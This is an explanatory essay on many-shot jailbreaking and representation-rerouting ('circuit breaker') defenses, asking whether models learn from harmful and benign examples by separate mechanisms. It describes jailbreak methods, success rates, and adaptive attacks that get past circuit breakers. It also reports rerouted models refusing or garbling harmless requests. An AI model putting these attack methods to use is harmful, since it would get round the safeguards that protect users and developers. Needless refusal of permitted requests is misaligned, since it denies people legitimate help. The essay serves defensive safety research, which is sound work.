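# Representation rerouting defenses as a test of whether harmful and benign in-context learning use separate mechanisms

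## What are in-context learning, many-shot jailbreaking and refusal training?

In-context learning (ICL) is a language model's ability to learn a task or pattern from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. In many-shot jailbreaking (MSJ), an attacker exploits this ability by filling the prompt with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests, and the model complies with the next one despite its training to refuse. Nobody has settled whether a model learns from harmful examples by the same internal process as from harmless ones. Representation rerouting (RR) is a defense that alters a model's internal activations on harmful text and is meant to leave its activations on other text unchanged. It bears on this question because it might stop a model from learning from harmful examples while still letting it learn from harmless ones.

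### Tokens, activations and learning from examples

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts each token from those before it. It turns every token into a long vector of numbers, which a stack of layers, often several dozen, revises one after another, drawing on the vectors of earlier tokens. The vector for a token at a given layer is called its representation, or activation. The model uses the last layer's output to compute a probability for every possible next token. Training sets the weights, which determine how each layer revises the vectors. A prompt changes the activations but not the weights, so anything the model learns from a prompt exists only in its activations and lasts only while it is processing that prompt.

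If a prompt contains the lines "sea: mer", "bread: pain" and then "house:", a capable model will probably continue with "maison", though the prompt never mentions translation or French. Each worked example is called a demonstration, or shot. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, tested translation with 1 or 64 such pairs and found that larger models did steadily better. Later models could take in far longer prompts, and *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2024) reported further gains on a wide range of tasks from hundreds or thousands of examples.

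What happens inside the model is less clear. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) lists several rival accounts. In one, the model acts like a Bayesian reasoner, weighing candidate tasks by how well each explains the examples so far. In another, its layers imitate steps of gradient descent, the procedure used to train its weights. Others hold that the algorithm varies with the task, the size of the model and the stage of training. If these last accounts are right, the model doesn't use a single mechanism even for harmless examples, so asking whether harmful and benign in-context learning share one mechanism or use two is a little too simple.

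### Refusal training and the scoring of jailbreaks

After the main phase of training, developers teach chat models to refuse harmful requests. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) describes the usual method as supervised fine-tuning on sample conversations, followed by reinforcement learning, which rewards good responses. The conversations mark which text comes from the user and which from the assistant, and the model learns to produce the assistant's part.

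Both methods supervise the model's outputs, so a polite refusal of a dangerous request scores well whatever activations led to it. Many different internal changes could therefore satisfy the same training. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) describes the typical result as a "refusal mechanism", in which the model identifies a request as harmful and declines it. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a harmful answer despite this training.

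HarmBench is a standard set of 510 harmful behaviors, 400 of them text-only, with a procedure for scoring attacks. An attack method writes prompts meant to elicit a given behavior, and the target model responds. A judge model then returns 1 if the response shows the behavior and 0 if it doesn't. The average of these scores is the attack success rate (ASR). For most behaviors, the judge is a version of Meta's Llama 2 13B that Mazeika and colleagues fine-tuned for this task.

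The judge counts a clear attempt as a success. If the request is for a program that secretly records keystrokes, buggy code still counts, because the benchmark measures the model's willingness rather than its skill. Scores from different papers aren't always comparable. Mazeika and colleagues found that under older metrics, which searched responses for set phrases, response length alone could change ASR by up to 30%.

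### Many-shot jailbreaking

Anil, Durmus and colleagues presented the standard study of the attack, *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, at NeurIPS in 2024. They had a model without harmlessness training write hundreds of harmful question-and-answer pairs. They shuffled the pairs, formatted them as a conversation between a user and an assistant, and added the real request at the end. They then sent all of this to the target model as a single query. Consumer chat products generally don't let users insert a fake conversation history, so the basic attack needs API access.

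The team tested the attack on Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B, all from 2023. They used up to 256 shots, though fewer fit in Llama 2's short context window. On yes-or-no questions about malevolent personality traits, around 128 shots were enough to make all five models adopt the harmful answers. It was harder to get the models to help with actual misuse. The table shows the percentage of Claude 2.0's responses that were harmful in four categories of request.

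| Shots | Violent or hateful | Deception | Discrimination | Regulated content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| 32 | 3.9 | 18.4 | 8.2 | 11.7 |
| 128 | 28.9 | 51.2 | 64.5 | 39.8 |
| 205 | 39.1 | 72.7 | 67.6 | 57.4 |

At eight shots the attack looks like a failure. Success rates are a blunt instrument down there, since a harmful answer can become a hundred times more likely and still almost never appear. Anil and colleagues therefore also measured negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to a particular harmful answer, averaged over many prompts. Lower NLL means a likelier answer. On every task it fell with the number of shots according to a power law:

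NLL(n) = C n^(−α) + K

Here n is the number of shots, C sets the height of the curve, α sets how fast NLL falls with more shots, and K is the floor that NLL approaches as n grows. When K is zero, taking logarithms gives log NLL = log C − α log n. This is a straight line on a log-log plot, with intercept log C and steepness α, which the paper calls the slope. The paper treats the intercept as a measure of how likely a harmful answer is with no demonstrations, although it is actually the value at one shot, since zero has no logarithm.

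If K is zero, an attacker needs (C/L)^(1/α) shots to bring the NLL down to L. If α were 0.5, a defense that doubled C would force the attacker to use four times as many shots, which would be a nuisance in a short context window but would matter little in a long one. A defense that brought α to zero would make extra shots useless.

Anil and colleagues found that ordinary safety training, using supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, raised the intercept but barely changed the slope. They then fine-tuned models on many-shot jailbreaking prompts with up to ten shots, always paired with a harmless response, and tested them with up to 30. The intercept rose again, but harmful demonstrations kept increasing the attack's effectiveness at about the same rate. In its plain-language account of the research, *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), Anthropic wrote that such fine-tuning "merely delayed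 the jailbreak". Later fine-tuning by Ackerman and Panickssery did flatten the slope, so the 2024 result does not hold for all fine-tuning.

In the same experiment, after enough supervised fine-tuning, benign demonstrations stopped making benign answers more likely, and their slope fell to roughly zero. Anil and colleagues attribute this to the model having already learned to give those answers, so the examples made no further difference. A slope near zero therefore does not necessarily mean that a model has lost in-context learning.

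Arora and colleagues reached a similar view of safety training with a different formula. One term is the prior, which is the probability the model assigns to a type of behavior before any examples. Other terms represent how strongly each example counts as evidence. In Llama 3.1 8B, the version trained to follow instructions had a lower prior on unsafe behavior than the base version, but enough demonstrations still overcame it.

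### Long-context attacks since 2024

Researchers have since tried the attack with longer prompts and on newer kinds of system, and some of the results are consistent with a model learning from examples. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) found that ASR rose with both the number and the proportion of harmful demonstrations, and it treats benign demonstrations as evidence in the opposite direction. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, tracked the activations of a fixed harmful request in two open models. As they increased the number of demonstrations from 1 to 16, the activations moved step by step from the region typical of harmful requests to the region typical of benign ones. They interpret this drift as a temporary form of fine-tuning inside the prompt. Their derivation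 is approximate and would apply equally to harmless examples.

Other results suggest that prompt length itself contributes to the attack's success. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, filled prompts of up to 128,000 tokens with harmful pairs, harmless pairs or meaningless filler text. On Llama models, 512 harmless pairs raised ASR at least as much as 512 harmful ones. Those prompts also opened with an instruction meant to loosen the model's behavior, so the increase can't be attributed to the harmless pairs alone. Still, a model can't learn to comply with harmful requests from dummy Latin filler, and a very long attack may succeed for reasons other than its demonstrations.

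Context length also affects AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) padded agents' tasks with up to 200,000 tokens of irrelevant material. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate on harmful tasks rose from about 5% to about 40%, while Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80%. Both models also got much worse at harmless tasks, and the researchers suspect that something other than safety training caused some of the refusals. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) uses no demonstrations. It scatters fragments of a harmful aim through contexts of up to 64,000 tokens and tests whether 15 frontier models refuse when they have to piece the aim together.

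### One mechanism or two?

The case for a shared mechanism began when Anil and colleagues measured ICL on six datasets unrelated to safety, including trivia, logic puzzles and commonsense questions, and found power laws of the same form as for jailbreaks. Larger models also learned faster from demonstrations on many tasks and were often easier to jailbreak with MSJ, as one would expect if the attack relied on ordinary ICL. The researchers concluded that if the circuits behind MSJ also support learning in general, it may be hard to remove the vulnerability without damaging a useful ability.

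The curves are weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than they seem. The benign ones come from the base model underlying Claude 2.0 and most of the harmful ones from finished chat models, so the comparison mixes differences between models with differences between tasks. More seriously, a power law is easy to produce. Anil and colleagues showed this with a toy model in which a single component averages information from all the shots. As the number of shots n grows, the average settles toward its long-run value, and the expected success of the attack approaches its limit with an error proportional to 1/n. They also derived the same exponent a second way, from the shrinking share of attention that goes to the marker at the start of the text. Neither derivation depends on whether the examples are harmful, so two entirely separate circuits would produce similar curves if each averaged over its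 examples.

Fitting better formulas doesn't settle the question either, because the formulas describe behavior, and quite different mechanisms can produce similar behavior. When Arora and colleagues compared four candidate laws on seven models, across both ability tests and jailbreaks, they found nearly the same average errors and declined to conclude that language models are Bayesian.

Intervening on a network can reveal more about how it learns than a learning curve can. If changing one part of the network stops it from learning from harmful examples but not from harmless ones, the two kinds of learning must differ somewhere. Refusal training is poorly suited to this test because it specifies only the model's output, not how the model changes internally. Representation rerouting is more promising because it acts directly on activations and treats harmful and harmless text separately. It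 was built as a defense rather than to test a theory of learning, so it resembles a natural experiment in which researchers can examine how an existing intervention affected each kind of learning.

A low ASR would not by itself show that rerouting had removed a model's ability to learn harmful answers from demonstrations. Anil and colleagues placed warnings before and after a 205-shot attack, and the success rate on deception requests fell from 61% to 2%. The warnings didn't change the weights, so the model still had whatever machinery it uses to learn from demonstrations. A rerouted model could likewise resist the attack while keeping the ability to learn from it.

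## How does representation rerouting work, and what did it achieve against single prompts?

Refusal training teaches a model not to begin a harmful answer, but the model can still write one if a jailbreak gets it past the refusal. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) proposed disrupting the model as it writes the answer. They reasoned that the activations behind bomb-making instructions, for example, don't depend on how the attacker asked for them, so a defense that acts on those activations shouldn't have to be designed for particular attacks.

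The paper calls any technique of this kind a "circuit breaker" and develops one, representation rerouting (RR), in detail. RR draws on representation engineering, which involves reading and altering a model's activations directly, and extends RMU, an earlier method for making models unlearn hazardous knowledge.

### The training procedure

RR training uses two copies of a model. One stays frozen and supplies the original activations for comparison. The other has LoRA adapters, small trainable matrices whose output is added to that of the model's existing weights. Training changes only the adapters. Zou and colleagues preferred this to changing the weights directly because it is more stable and preserves ordinary behavior better. The adapters have no effect at first, so the two copies start out producing the same activations.

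At each step, both copies process harmful text from the circuit breaker set and harmless text from the retain set. On harmful text, the aim is to make the new activation point in a direction unrelated to the old one. The rerouting loss, which training tries to reduce, is:

L_s = ReLU(cos(h_old, h_new))

Here h_old is the frozen copy's activation and h_new is the activation of the copy in training. Their cosine similarity, cos, is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves others unchanged.

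Suppose an activation had only two numbers and the frozen copy produced (3, 4), a vector of length 5. If the copy being trained produced (4, 3), the dot product would be 24 and the cosine 24/25, for a loss of 0.96, so training would keep turning the vector away from (3, 4). If it produced (4, −3), the dot product would be 12 − 12 = 0, and the loss would also be 0. If it produced (−3, −4), the cosine would be −1, which ReLU turns into a loss of 0. Without ReLU, training would continue past the right angle and turn the activation toward the opposite of the original direction.

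The loss pushes the activation away from its original direction without specifying a new one. Each activation in the models that Zou and colleagues trained has 4,096 numbers, which leaves 4,095 independent directions at right angles to the original.

On harmless text, the retain loss is the ordinary straight-line distance between the two activations, also known as the L2 distance:

L_r = ‖h_old − h_new‖

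This is stricter than a penalty on direction alone. The vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) point the same way, so their cosine is 1, but they are 5 units apart. Harmless activations have to keep both their direction and their length, while harmful activations can change length freely.

The total loss is a weighted sum, c_s L_s + c_r L_r, and the weights change as training proceeds:

c_s = α(1 − t/2T)

c_r = αt/2T

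Here t is the current step, T is the total number of steps and α is a constant, unrelated to the exponent in the power law for many-shot jailbreaking. With α = 10 and T = 150, the weights are as follows.

| Step | Weight on rerouting (c_s) | Weight on retaining (c_r) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 75 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| 150 | 5 | 5 |

Early in training, almost all the weight is on disrupting harmful activations, and later steps put more weight on keeping harmless ones unchanged. The weights always add up to α, so α scales the whole loss without changing the balance between its parts. The weights are equal by the end, but the two losses may not have equal influence, because the rerouting loss can never exceed 1 and the retain loss has no upper limit.

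Zou and colleagues applied RR to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v2. They put adapters in all the linear layers from layer 0 to layer 20 and computed the rerouting loss at layers 10 and 20. Both models have 32 layers, so roughly the last third kept its original weights. They set α to 10 for Llama-3 and 5 for Mistral, and trained for 150 steps with a batch size of 16. This took 20 minutes on a single A100 GPU, which is very little compute compared with the training that produced these models.

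### Choosing the training text

For the circuit breaker set, the team had a model without safety restrictions write short harmful requests and answers in many categories. They then discarded samples that closely resembled HarmBench's standard behaviors, because they planned to test on HarmBench. The retain set combined UltraChat, a collection of instructional conversations, with XSTest, a set built to detect models that refuse too readily.

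Llama-3 complicated training because it already refused most harmful requests. When the prompt includes a harmful request, the model's activations may reflect refusal more than the harmful answer, in which case training would reroute the refusal representations instead. The team therefore removed the requests from the circuit breaker set and kept only the harmful answers. This roughly reproduces the model's state after a successful jailbreak, when it has already begun a harmful answer.

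Llama-3's retain set included conversations in which the assistant refuses a harmful request, to preserve the model's existing refusal behavior. These conversations still contain the harmful request, so rerouting could easily disrupt the activations that lead to the refusal. The retain loss penalizes that disruption. The model is meant to keep refusing normally and to produce incoherent output only when an attack gets past the refusal.

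Zou and colleagues also applied the rerouting loss to both the user's and the assistant's text in the circuit breaker set, so training reroutes the model's representations of harmful text it reads as well as harmful text it writes. This matters for many-shot jailbreaking because the model reads all the demonstrations before it writes anything.

### Which choices mattered

The team removed or replaced parts of the training recipe and measured the attack success rate on Llama-3, averaged over six attacks. The rate was 2.5% with the full recipe, 5.8% without the training text designed to bypass refusal, and 0.6% without refusals in the retain set. But leaving out the refusals also made the model worse at ordinary conversation.

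The researchers also tried losses that pull harmful activations toward a random vector instead of pushing them away from the original. On Llama-3, RMU's loss failed to converge, as did a version using random vectors centered on zero. A version using random positive vectors converged, but with an ASR of 9.7%. The ranking was different on Mistral, where RMU's loss gave an ASR of 2.8%, random positive vectors 6.1% and RR 7.0%, but RMU's loss did more damage to the model's general ability. RR's cosine loss didn't give the lowest ASR on both models, but it worked on both with little damage to general ability. Since quite different destinations all gave some protection, moving the activation away from its original value may matter more than where it ends up.

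Protection also depended on the topic of the training text. The team divided the circuit breaker set into six categories of harm, trained a separate model on each and tested every model on all six. The Llama-3 models were best protected in the category they were trained on. Training on the broad category of harmful and illegal activities carried over to other categories better than training on cybercrime. Protection carried over between categories more readily in the Mistral models. At least on Llama-3, then, RR doesn't seem to have found a single signal of harmfulness that covers every topic equally well.

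A simple reaction to forbidden words wouldn't explain the results either. A commenter on *Breaking Circuit Breakers*, a 2024 blog post that tested the method, pointed out that a rerouted model correctly rejected "how can I put my boss to sleep forever". It also rejected harmful requests translated into French.

### What a rerouted model writes

Under attack, a rerouted model often starts a harmful answer and then lapses into meaningless text before giving any useful information. Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, also noticed "stutter-like behavior" late in many responses. Zou and colleagues found that the activations can change before the text breaks down. When they supplied the plain opening of a drug recipe, the activations shifted before the model had written anything, but when they disguised the drug's name, the shift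 came only after Mistral had started writing.

The training procedure never specifies what the model should write instead of the harmful answer. The layers after layer 20 keep their original weights but receive activations unlike those they normally handle, which probably produces gibberish. Zou and colleagues mention steering harmful activations toward a refusal or toward the token that ends a response, but they left this to future work. They also suggest that a developer could detect the change in activations, stop the response and show the user a message.

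The HarmBench judge counts both refusals and gibberish as failed attacks, so a low ASR for a rerouted model does not show that the model declined the requests.

RR can also make a model refuse harmless requests. On 500 real requests from ordinary users, Zou and colleagues found that it raised Llama-3's refusal rate from 2.2% to 6.2%, counting incoherent responses as refusals. *Breaking Circuit Breakers*, written days after the code came out, found a much larger increase, from 4% to 38.5%, on OR-Bench, a benchmark of harmless requests that look harmful.

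Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026), in *AnchorRep*, counted garbled responses separately, since a test that looks for refusals will miss them. On OR-Bench, their circuit-breaker version of Llama-3-8B gave gibberish in 77% of responses, and their version of Mistral-7B did so in 22.1%. They were comparing circuit breakers with their own rival defense, and they retrained the model instead of using the public one. The 77% may therefore reflect RR's sensitivity to its training run as much as the method in general. The result does show that holding activations in place on a retain set doesn't guarantee normal behavior on other harmless text.

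### Results against standard attacks

Zou and colleagues tested the two rerouted models on HarmBench requests, both without an attack and with nine kinds of attack. They used HarmBench's judge and checked its verdicts by hand. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in percent.

| Test | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B with RR | Mistral-7B | Mistral-7B with RR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 12.4 | 1.2 | 57.8 | 4.9 |
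| Human-written jailbreaks | 8.3 | 0.0 | 77.4 | 6.8 |
| AutoDAN | 3.7 | 0.0 | 93.4 | 0.0 |
| TAP-T | 17.4 | 2.1 | 85.8 | 17.5 |
| PAIR | 18.7 | 7.5 | 69.5 | 23.3 |
| GCG | 44.5 | 2.5 | 88.7 | 11.2 |
| Translated requests | 19.3 | 3.5 | 34.1 | 7.3 |
| Prefilling | 84.9 | 3.3 | 95.0 | 4.9 |
| Input embedding | 80.4 | 9.6 | 92.1 | 15.7 |
| Activation (RepE) attack | 91.2 | 8.7 | 73.7 | 6.2 |
| Average | 38.1 | 3.8 | 76.7 | 9.8 |

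AutoDAN, TAP-T and PAIR are automated methods that produce readable jailbreak prompts. GCG uses information from inside the target model to find a string of characters, usually meaningless, that makes the model comply. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the opening words of the assistant's reply and lets the model continue. Two other attacks need even more access, because one alters the vectors that enter the model and the other alters the activations inside it.

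RR cut the average by 90% on Llama-3 and by 87% on Mistral. On Llama-3, about four-fifths of the drop came from GCG and the three attacks listed after translated requests. The ordinary model already resisted most of the other attacks fairly well, so RR had less room to improve on them.

Prefilling is the best test of the original idea because it skips the refusal. Once the reply has begun with apparent agreement, a defense that only strengthens the refusal would do little. RR reduced the success rate of these attacks from 84.9% against ordinary Llama-3 to 3.3%, which means that it usually stopped the model partway through an answer, as its designers had intended.

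A comparison with adversarial training, which trains a model against examples of attacks, supports the claim that RR isn't limited to one kind of attack. GCG succeeded 7.8% of the time against R2D2, a relative of Mistral 7B trained against GCG, and 11.2% of the time against rerouted Mistral. But prefilling succeeded 46.9% of the time against R2D2 and only 4.9% against rerouted Mistral. R2D2's average attack success rate across all ten tests was 31.7%.

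The paper describes the attacks as unseen, and they were not in the training text. But the team chose settings such as α by checking results on a fixed set of attack prompts from HarmBench's validation set, so some of the benchmark's attacks indirectly influenced the final models. PAIR, which needs only ordinary text, also remained fairly effective, especially against Mistral.

The method also worked on models that handle images or use software tools. RR reduced a Mistral-based image model's compliance with harmful requests from 91.0% to 14.3% when the researchers altered the images to provoke a harmful reply. It reduced compliance from 82% to 14% in a Llama-3 agent forced to begin its response with a harmful tool call. On standard benchmarks, both rerouted chat models scored about the same as the originals.

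### Cygnet

Several of the paper's authors worked at Gray Swan AI, a security company that built a product called Cygnet on the same research. Gray Swan's *Cygnet v1.0.0* page describes an 8-billion-parameter model developed from Llama-3-8B. Zou and colleagues tested a version of it and found an average attack success rate of 0.8%. Every attack had a success rate of zero except the one on input embeddings, which had a rate of 7.9%.

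Cygnet combines circuit breakers with other methods for controlling activations, so its scores can't be credited to RR alone. Gray Swan also listed short context windows for Cygnet, 16,000 tokens for the main model and 4,000 for the Instruct version, which would limit many-shot jailbreaking whatever the model had learned.

### Attackers who adapt

Tests against existing attacks can make a defense look stronger than it is, because people designed those attacks for other targets. Researchers soon tried adaptive attacks, which the attacker adjusts to the defense, on the rerouted models that the team had released.

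Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, retested the attack on input embeddings. The original tests had found success rates of 9.6% on rerouted Llama-3 and 15.7% on rerouted Mistral. Both rates rose to 100% when they improved the attack and generated several responses to each request instead of one. The same attack also reached 100% on three models without RR, so the result doesn't show that rerouting is especially vulnerable. Schwinn and Geisler call the test unrealistically strong for models that users can reach only through a company's service, since those users can't supply their own embeddings. The attack is a realistic threat to models whose weights anyone can download.

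Attacks that use ordinary tokens are more informative about everyday use. Geisler and colleagues pointed out that GCG usually targets a fixed agreeable opening, which a model can produce without then saying anything harmful. When they targeted harmful responses in general instead, the attack's success rate on rerouted Llama-3 rose from 2% to 23%, compared with 73% on ordinary Llama-3. RR still stopped many attacks that would have worked on the original model.

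The jump to 23% is a fairer comparison than the rise from 2% to 50% reported in the paper's abstract. The 2% comes from the full benchmark, but the 50% comes from a subset of requests on which a standard attack had already succeeded against ordinary Llama-3. The attack that reached 50% also started from harmful responses collected from that model.

*LatentBreak* (Mura, Piras and colleagues, 2025) introduces an attack that uses the target model's activations as feedback. Four older attacks succeeded at most 1.6% of the time against the rerouted models. The new attack succeeded 5.7% of the time on rerouted Llama-3 and 23.9% on rerouted Mistral, compared with 28.3% and 75.5% on ordinary models from the same families. Again, RR reduced the success rate by a large factor, and Mistral was more vulnerable than Llama-3.

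Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) report the worst result for RR against attacks that use ordinary text. Their paper, *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 defenses, assuming an attacker who has plenty of computing power and knows how the defense works. The attack on circuit breakers succeeded on 100% of the HarmBench requests tried. The paper wrongly groups circuit breakers with defenses that train on known attacks, when RR trains on harmful text rather than attack prompts, but this doesn't affect the measured result.

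The gap between 23% and 100% probably reflects differences in the attackers' effort as well as their methods. Geisler and colleagues say that a limited computing budget kept them from exploring the rerouted model thoroughly. Nasr and colleagues tested whether a defense could be broken at all, and deliberately ignored how much computing that took.

Combining attacks can also undo much of the benefit. In *When Grammar Guides the Attack*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested rerouted Llama-3 on 50 harmful requests. RR reduced the success rate of a prompt-based attack from 82% to 6%, and that of an attack exploiting a feature that controls output format from 84% to 32%. The two attacks together succeeded on 78% of requests, compared with 94% on ordinary Llama-3.

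Zhang and colleagues suggest that the prompt kept the model from forming the harmful activations that RR reroutes, while the format control made it continue with the harmful content. If they are right, RR protects a model only when harmful text produces activations similar to those RR was trained to reroute, and an attacker could get around it by eliciting the same answer through different activations. The success rates are consistent with this explanation, but confirming it would require measuring the model's activations.

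RR still works against ordinary attacks. *TraceRouter++* (2026) reports that circuit breakers on Mistral-7B blocked an average of 90.6% of attacks across five standard types, while the unprotected model blocked 6.6%. The attack success rate of 9.4% is close to the 9.8% that Zou and colleagues found two years earlier with a different mix of attacks.

The adaptive results count against the paper's strongest claim, that circuit breakers remove a model's ability to produce harmful outputs. An attack can only elicit outputs the model is still able to produce, so RR evidently leaves much of that ability in place and makes it harder to trigger.

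Zou and colleagues claim robustness only for single-turn conversations and for content that a model should never produce. Their circuit breaker set consists of short requests and answers, and none of their ten tests fills the prompt with demonstrations.

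## What would separate mechanisms predict, and can a defense test the prediction?

A rerouted model might resist a long prompt of harmful demonstrations but still pick up harmless tasks from examples. Rerouting could produce this result by disabling one of two separate learning mechanisms, but a model with only one way of learning could behave the same way if something else in it reacted to harmful text. The result therefore wouldn't show that the model learns from harmful and harmless examples by separate mechanisms.

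### Three hypotheses

Anil and colleagues derived a power law from a toy model of learning from demonstrations. Given the prompt "banana yellow, grass green, blood red, sky", the model's early layers gather the information in each pair onto its last word. In a middle layer, a single attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) averages over the pairs. The remaining layers combine this average with "sky" to produce "blue". Real models are more complicated, but the toy model is enough to state three hypotheses.

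Under the separability hypothesis, one component averages over harmful demonstrations and another averages over benign demonstrations. The two may share their early and late layers, but the hypothesis requires that, for each component, some change to the weights can disable it and leave the other working. The psychologist Saul Sternberg's *Separate modifiability, mental modules, and the use of pure and composite measures* (2001) defines a mental module in the same way, as a part of a process that one can change without changing the other parts.

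A model might instead have one component that averages over all demonstrations, with no independent safeguard. Its later layers would use the average in the same way whether the answer was a color or a recipe for a poison. Any defense that stopped the model from learning harmful answers would then also damage its ability to learn harmless ones.

A model might instead have a single learning component and a content check, a process that reacts to harmful text regardless of what led the model to it. The model would learn just as well from harmful demonstrations as from others, but the check would disrupt the answer. The check might act while the model was writing or earlier, while it was reading the prompt.

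| Hypothesis | Harmful demonstrations after rerouting | Benign few-shot tasks after rerouting |
|---|---|---|
| Separate learning mechanisms | Blocked | Preserved |
| One learning mechanism, no safeguard | Blocked only if benign learning suffers too | Preserved only if harmful learning survives |
| One learning mechanism plus a content check | Blocked | Preserved |

These predictions assume that rerouting is effective enough to exploit any separation the model has. If it is, a defense that blocked harmful learning and preserved benign learning would be evidence against a single mechanism with no safeguard. That result would not distinguish separate mechanisms from a content check, because both predict it.

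The content check is realistic, because Zou and colleagues built one. They trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, to tell harmful text from harmless text, using the same two training sets as for RR. When a probe flagged any token in a response, the system stopped and gave a refusal instead. The model's weights stayed the same, so its ability to learn from examples did too. Over five tests on Llama-3, the better probe cut the average attack success rate from 32.6% to 6.8%, compared with 3.1% for RR. On Mistral it cut the rate from 80.6% to 14.3%, compared with 11.2% for RR. The attacks weren't designed to fool the probes, so the probes are probably less effective than these results suggest. Still, a defense can evidently achieve most of RR's reduction in attack success without changing how the model learns.

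What a model learns is distinct from the process that learns it. Anil and colleagues found that demonstrations about discrimination alone did not get Claude 2.0 to answer requests about deception, but that demonstrations from every category except deception did. *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* (2026) puts benign and harmful examples of compliance in the same prompt to test whether they add up along a single "comply" dimension or support more specific beliefs about whether to answer harmful requests. Specific beliefs would not be evidence of separate mechanisms, since a single learner can draw narrow conclusions from narrow evidence, just as it can learn French from one prompt and arithmetic from another.

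### What a dissociation can establish

Neuropsychologists have argued over this kind of inference since the 1950s, because they too try to work out a system's parts from what it can still do after damage. The philosopher Martin Davies, in *Double Dissociation* (2010), traces the modern version to Hans-Lukas Teuber. In 1955 Teuber considered damage to the temporal lobes that impairs the ability to tell things apart by sight but not by touch. This is a single dissociation, and it might mean only that the visual task is more vulnerable to damage. Teuber wanted a double dissociation, in which a second patient, with damage elsewhere, shows the reverse pattern.

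Two patients with memory problems show why the reverse pattern matters. After surgery on both temporal lobes, the patient known as HM could repeat six digits but could not form new long-term memories. This fitted the leading theory of the 1960s, in which information had to pass through short-term memory to reach long-term memory, because HM might have lost only the later stage. But a patient known as KF, who had a head injury, could recall only the first of two digits and yet learned new material normally. When the psychologist Tim Shallice first heard of the case, he replied that it was "theoretically impossible". Together, the two cases shifted opinion toward theories in which information can reach long-term memory without passing through the short-term store.

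A rerouted model that resisted harmful demonstrations but still learned from benign ones would provide only half of a double dissociation, like HM's case without KF's. The other half would be a model that had lost the ability to learn from benign demonstrations but still learned from harmful ones. The models that Anil and colleagues fine-tuned had a flat benign slope and a steep harmful one, but they aren't a clear example because they may have had nothing left to learn from the benign demonstrations.

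Difficulty is the usual alternative explanation for a single dissociation. Shallice's example is a patient who can read common words but not rare ones. This isn't evidence of separate systems for common and rare words, since rare words are harder to read. Harmful demonstrations may also be harder, because they have to overcome safety training, whereas benign demonstrations often push a model toward answers it was already likely to give.

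Even a double dissociation can arise within one system. Suppose that mild damage barely affects reading and severe damage nearly eliminates it, while object naming declines steadily as damage increases. A mildly injured patient might then read better than they name, and a badly injured patient might name better than they read. Shallice's remedy is to compare the patients with each other on each task. Good evidence requires one patient to be the better reader and the other to be the better namer. In this example, the badly injured patient is worse at both. The equivalent for language models would be two modified models, one of which is better than the other at learning from harmful demonstrations but worse at learning from benign ones.

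Nick Chater, in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?* (2003), argues that even a double dissociation does not prove that two mechanisms are separate. Suppose one person is allergic to prawns but can eat peanuts, and another is allergic to peanuts but can eat prawns. People digest both foods in the same system, apart from some small chemical difference that probably comes late in the process, but someone who knew nothing of anatomy might conclude from the allergies that there were two systems. A content check would resemble an allergy, because the model would process all demonstrations in the same way but react badly to some of them.

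Another of Chater's examples is a person who injures the right hand they normally use both to write on a blackboard and to pick fruit. They can no longer write, but they can still pick fruit with their left hand. Benign few-shot tasks often have a similar backup. A model can usually label film reviews as positive or negative from what it learned in training, so it might do well on such a task even after losing much of its ability to learn from the prompt.

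Simulations also show that a double dissociation can arise by chance in a single mechanism. In *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, Juola and Plunkett (1998) trained a small neural network to produce English plurals and past tenses by a single mechanism. They then damaged the same network 1,065 times, each time removing a random 3% of its connections. Some of the damaged networks did much better on regular verbs than on irregular nouns, and others did the reverse, even though the damage was equally severe in all of them. Sternberg notes that, according to Bullinaria and Chater, this happens only in relatively small networks, so it may be less of a problem for language models. Rerouting also isn't random damage. But a result from one rerouted model comes from a single training run, and repeating the run would show how much of the result was due to chance.

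The inference can also fail when a system does have separate parts. *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* describes damaging a simple electrical system piece by piece, and argues that double dissociations in a modular system typically won't reveal what its modules are.

Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, proposed a stricter test. If a single process drives performance on two tasks, and more of it never hurts either one, then the two scores can't move in opposite directions. They looked for a reversed association, in which the scores move together between some conditions and in opposite directions between others. A researcher could apply this to RR by training at several strengths and measuring both kinds of learning at each. A reversed association would be good evidence of more than one process, but the additional process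 could be a content check rather than a second way of learning.

Davies concludes that a double dissociation supports the best available explanation but does not prove it. Teuber's earlier description of it as "what is needed for conclusive proof" claimed too much. Despite raising objections, Chater allows that even a single dissociation can be powerful evidence if a whole class of theories can't reproduce it. The basic rerouting result could offer little more than this. If difficulty and backups didn't explain the difference, it could make a single mechanism with no safeguard implausible, but it would not rule out the other two hypotheses.

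### Height, slope and floor

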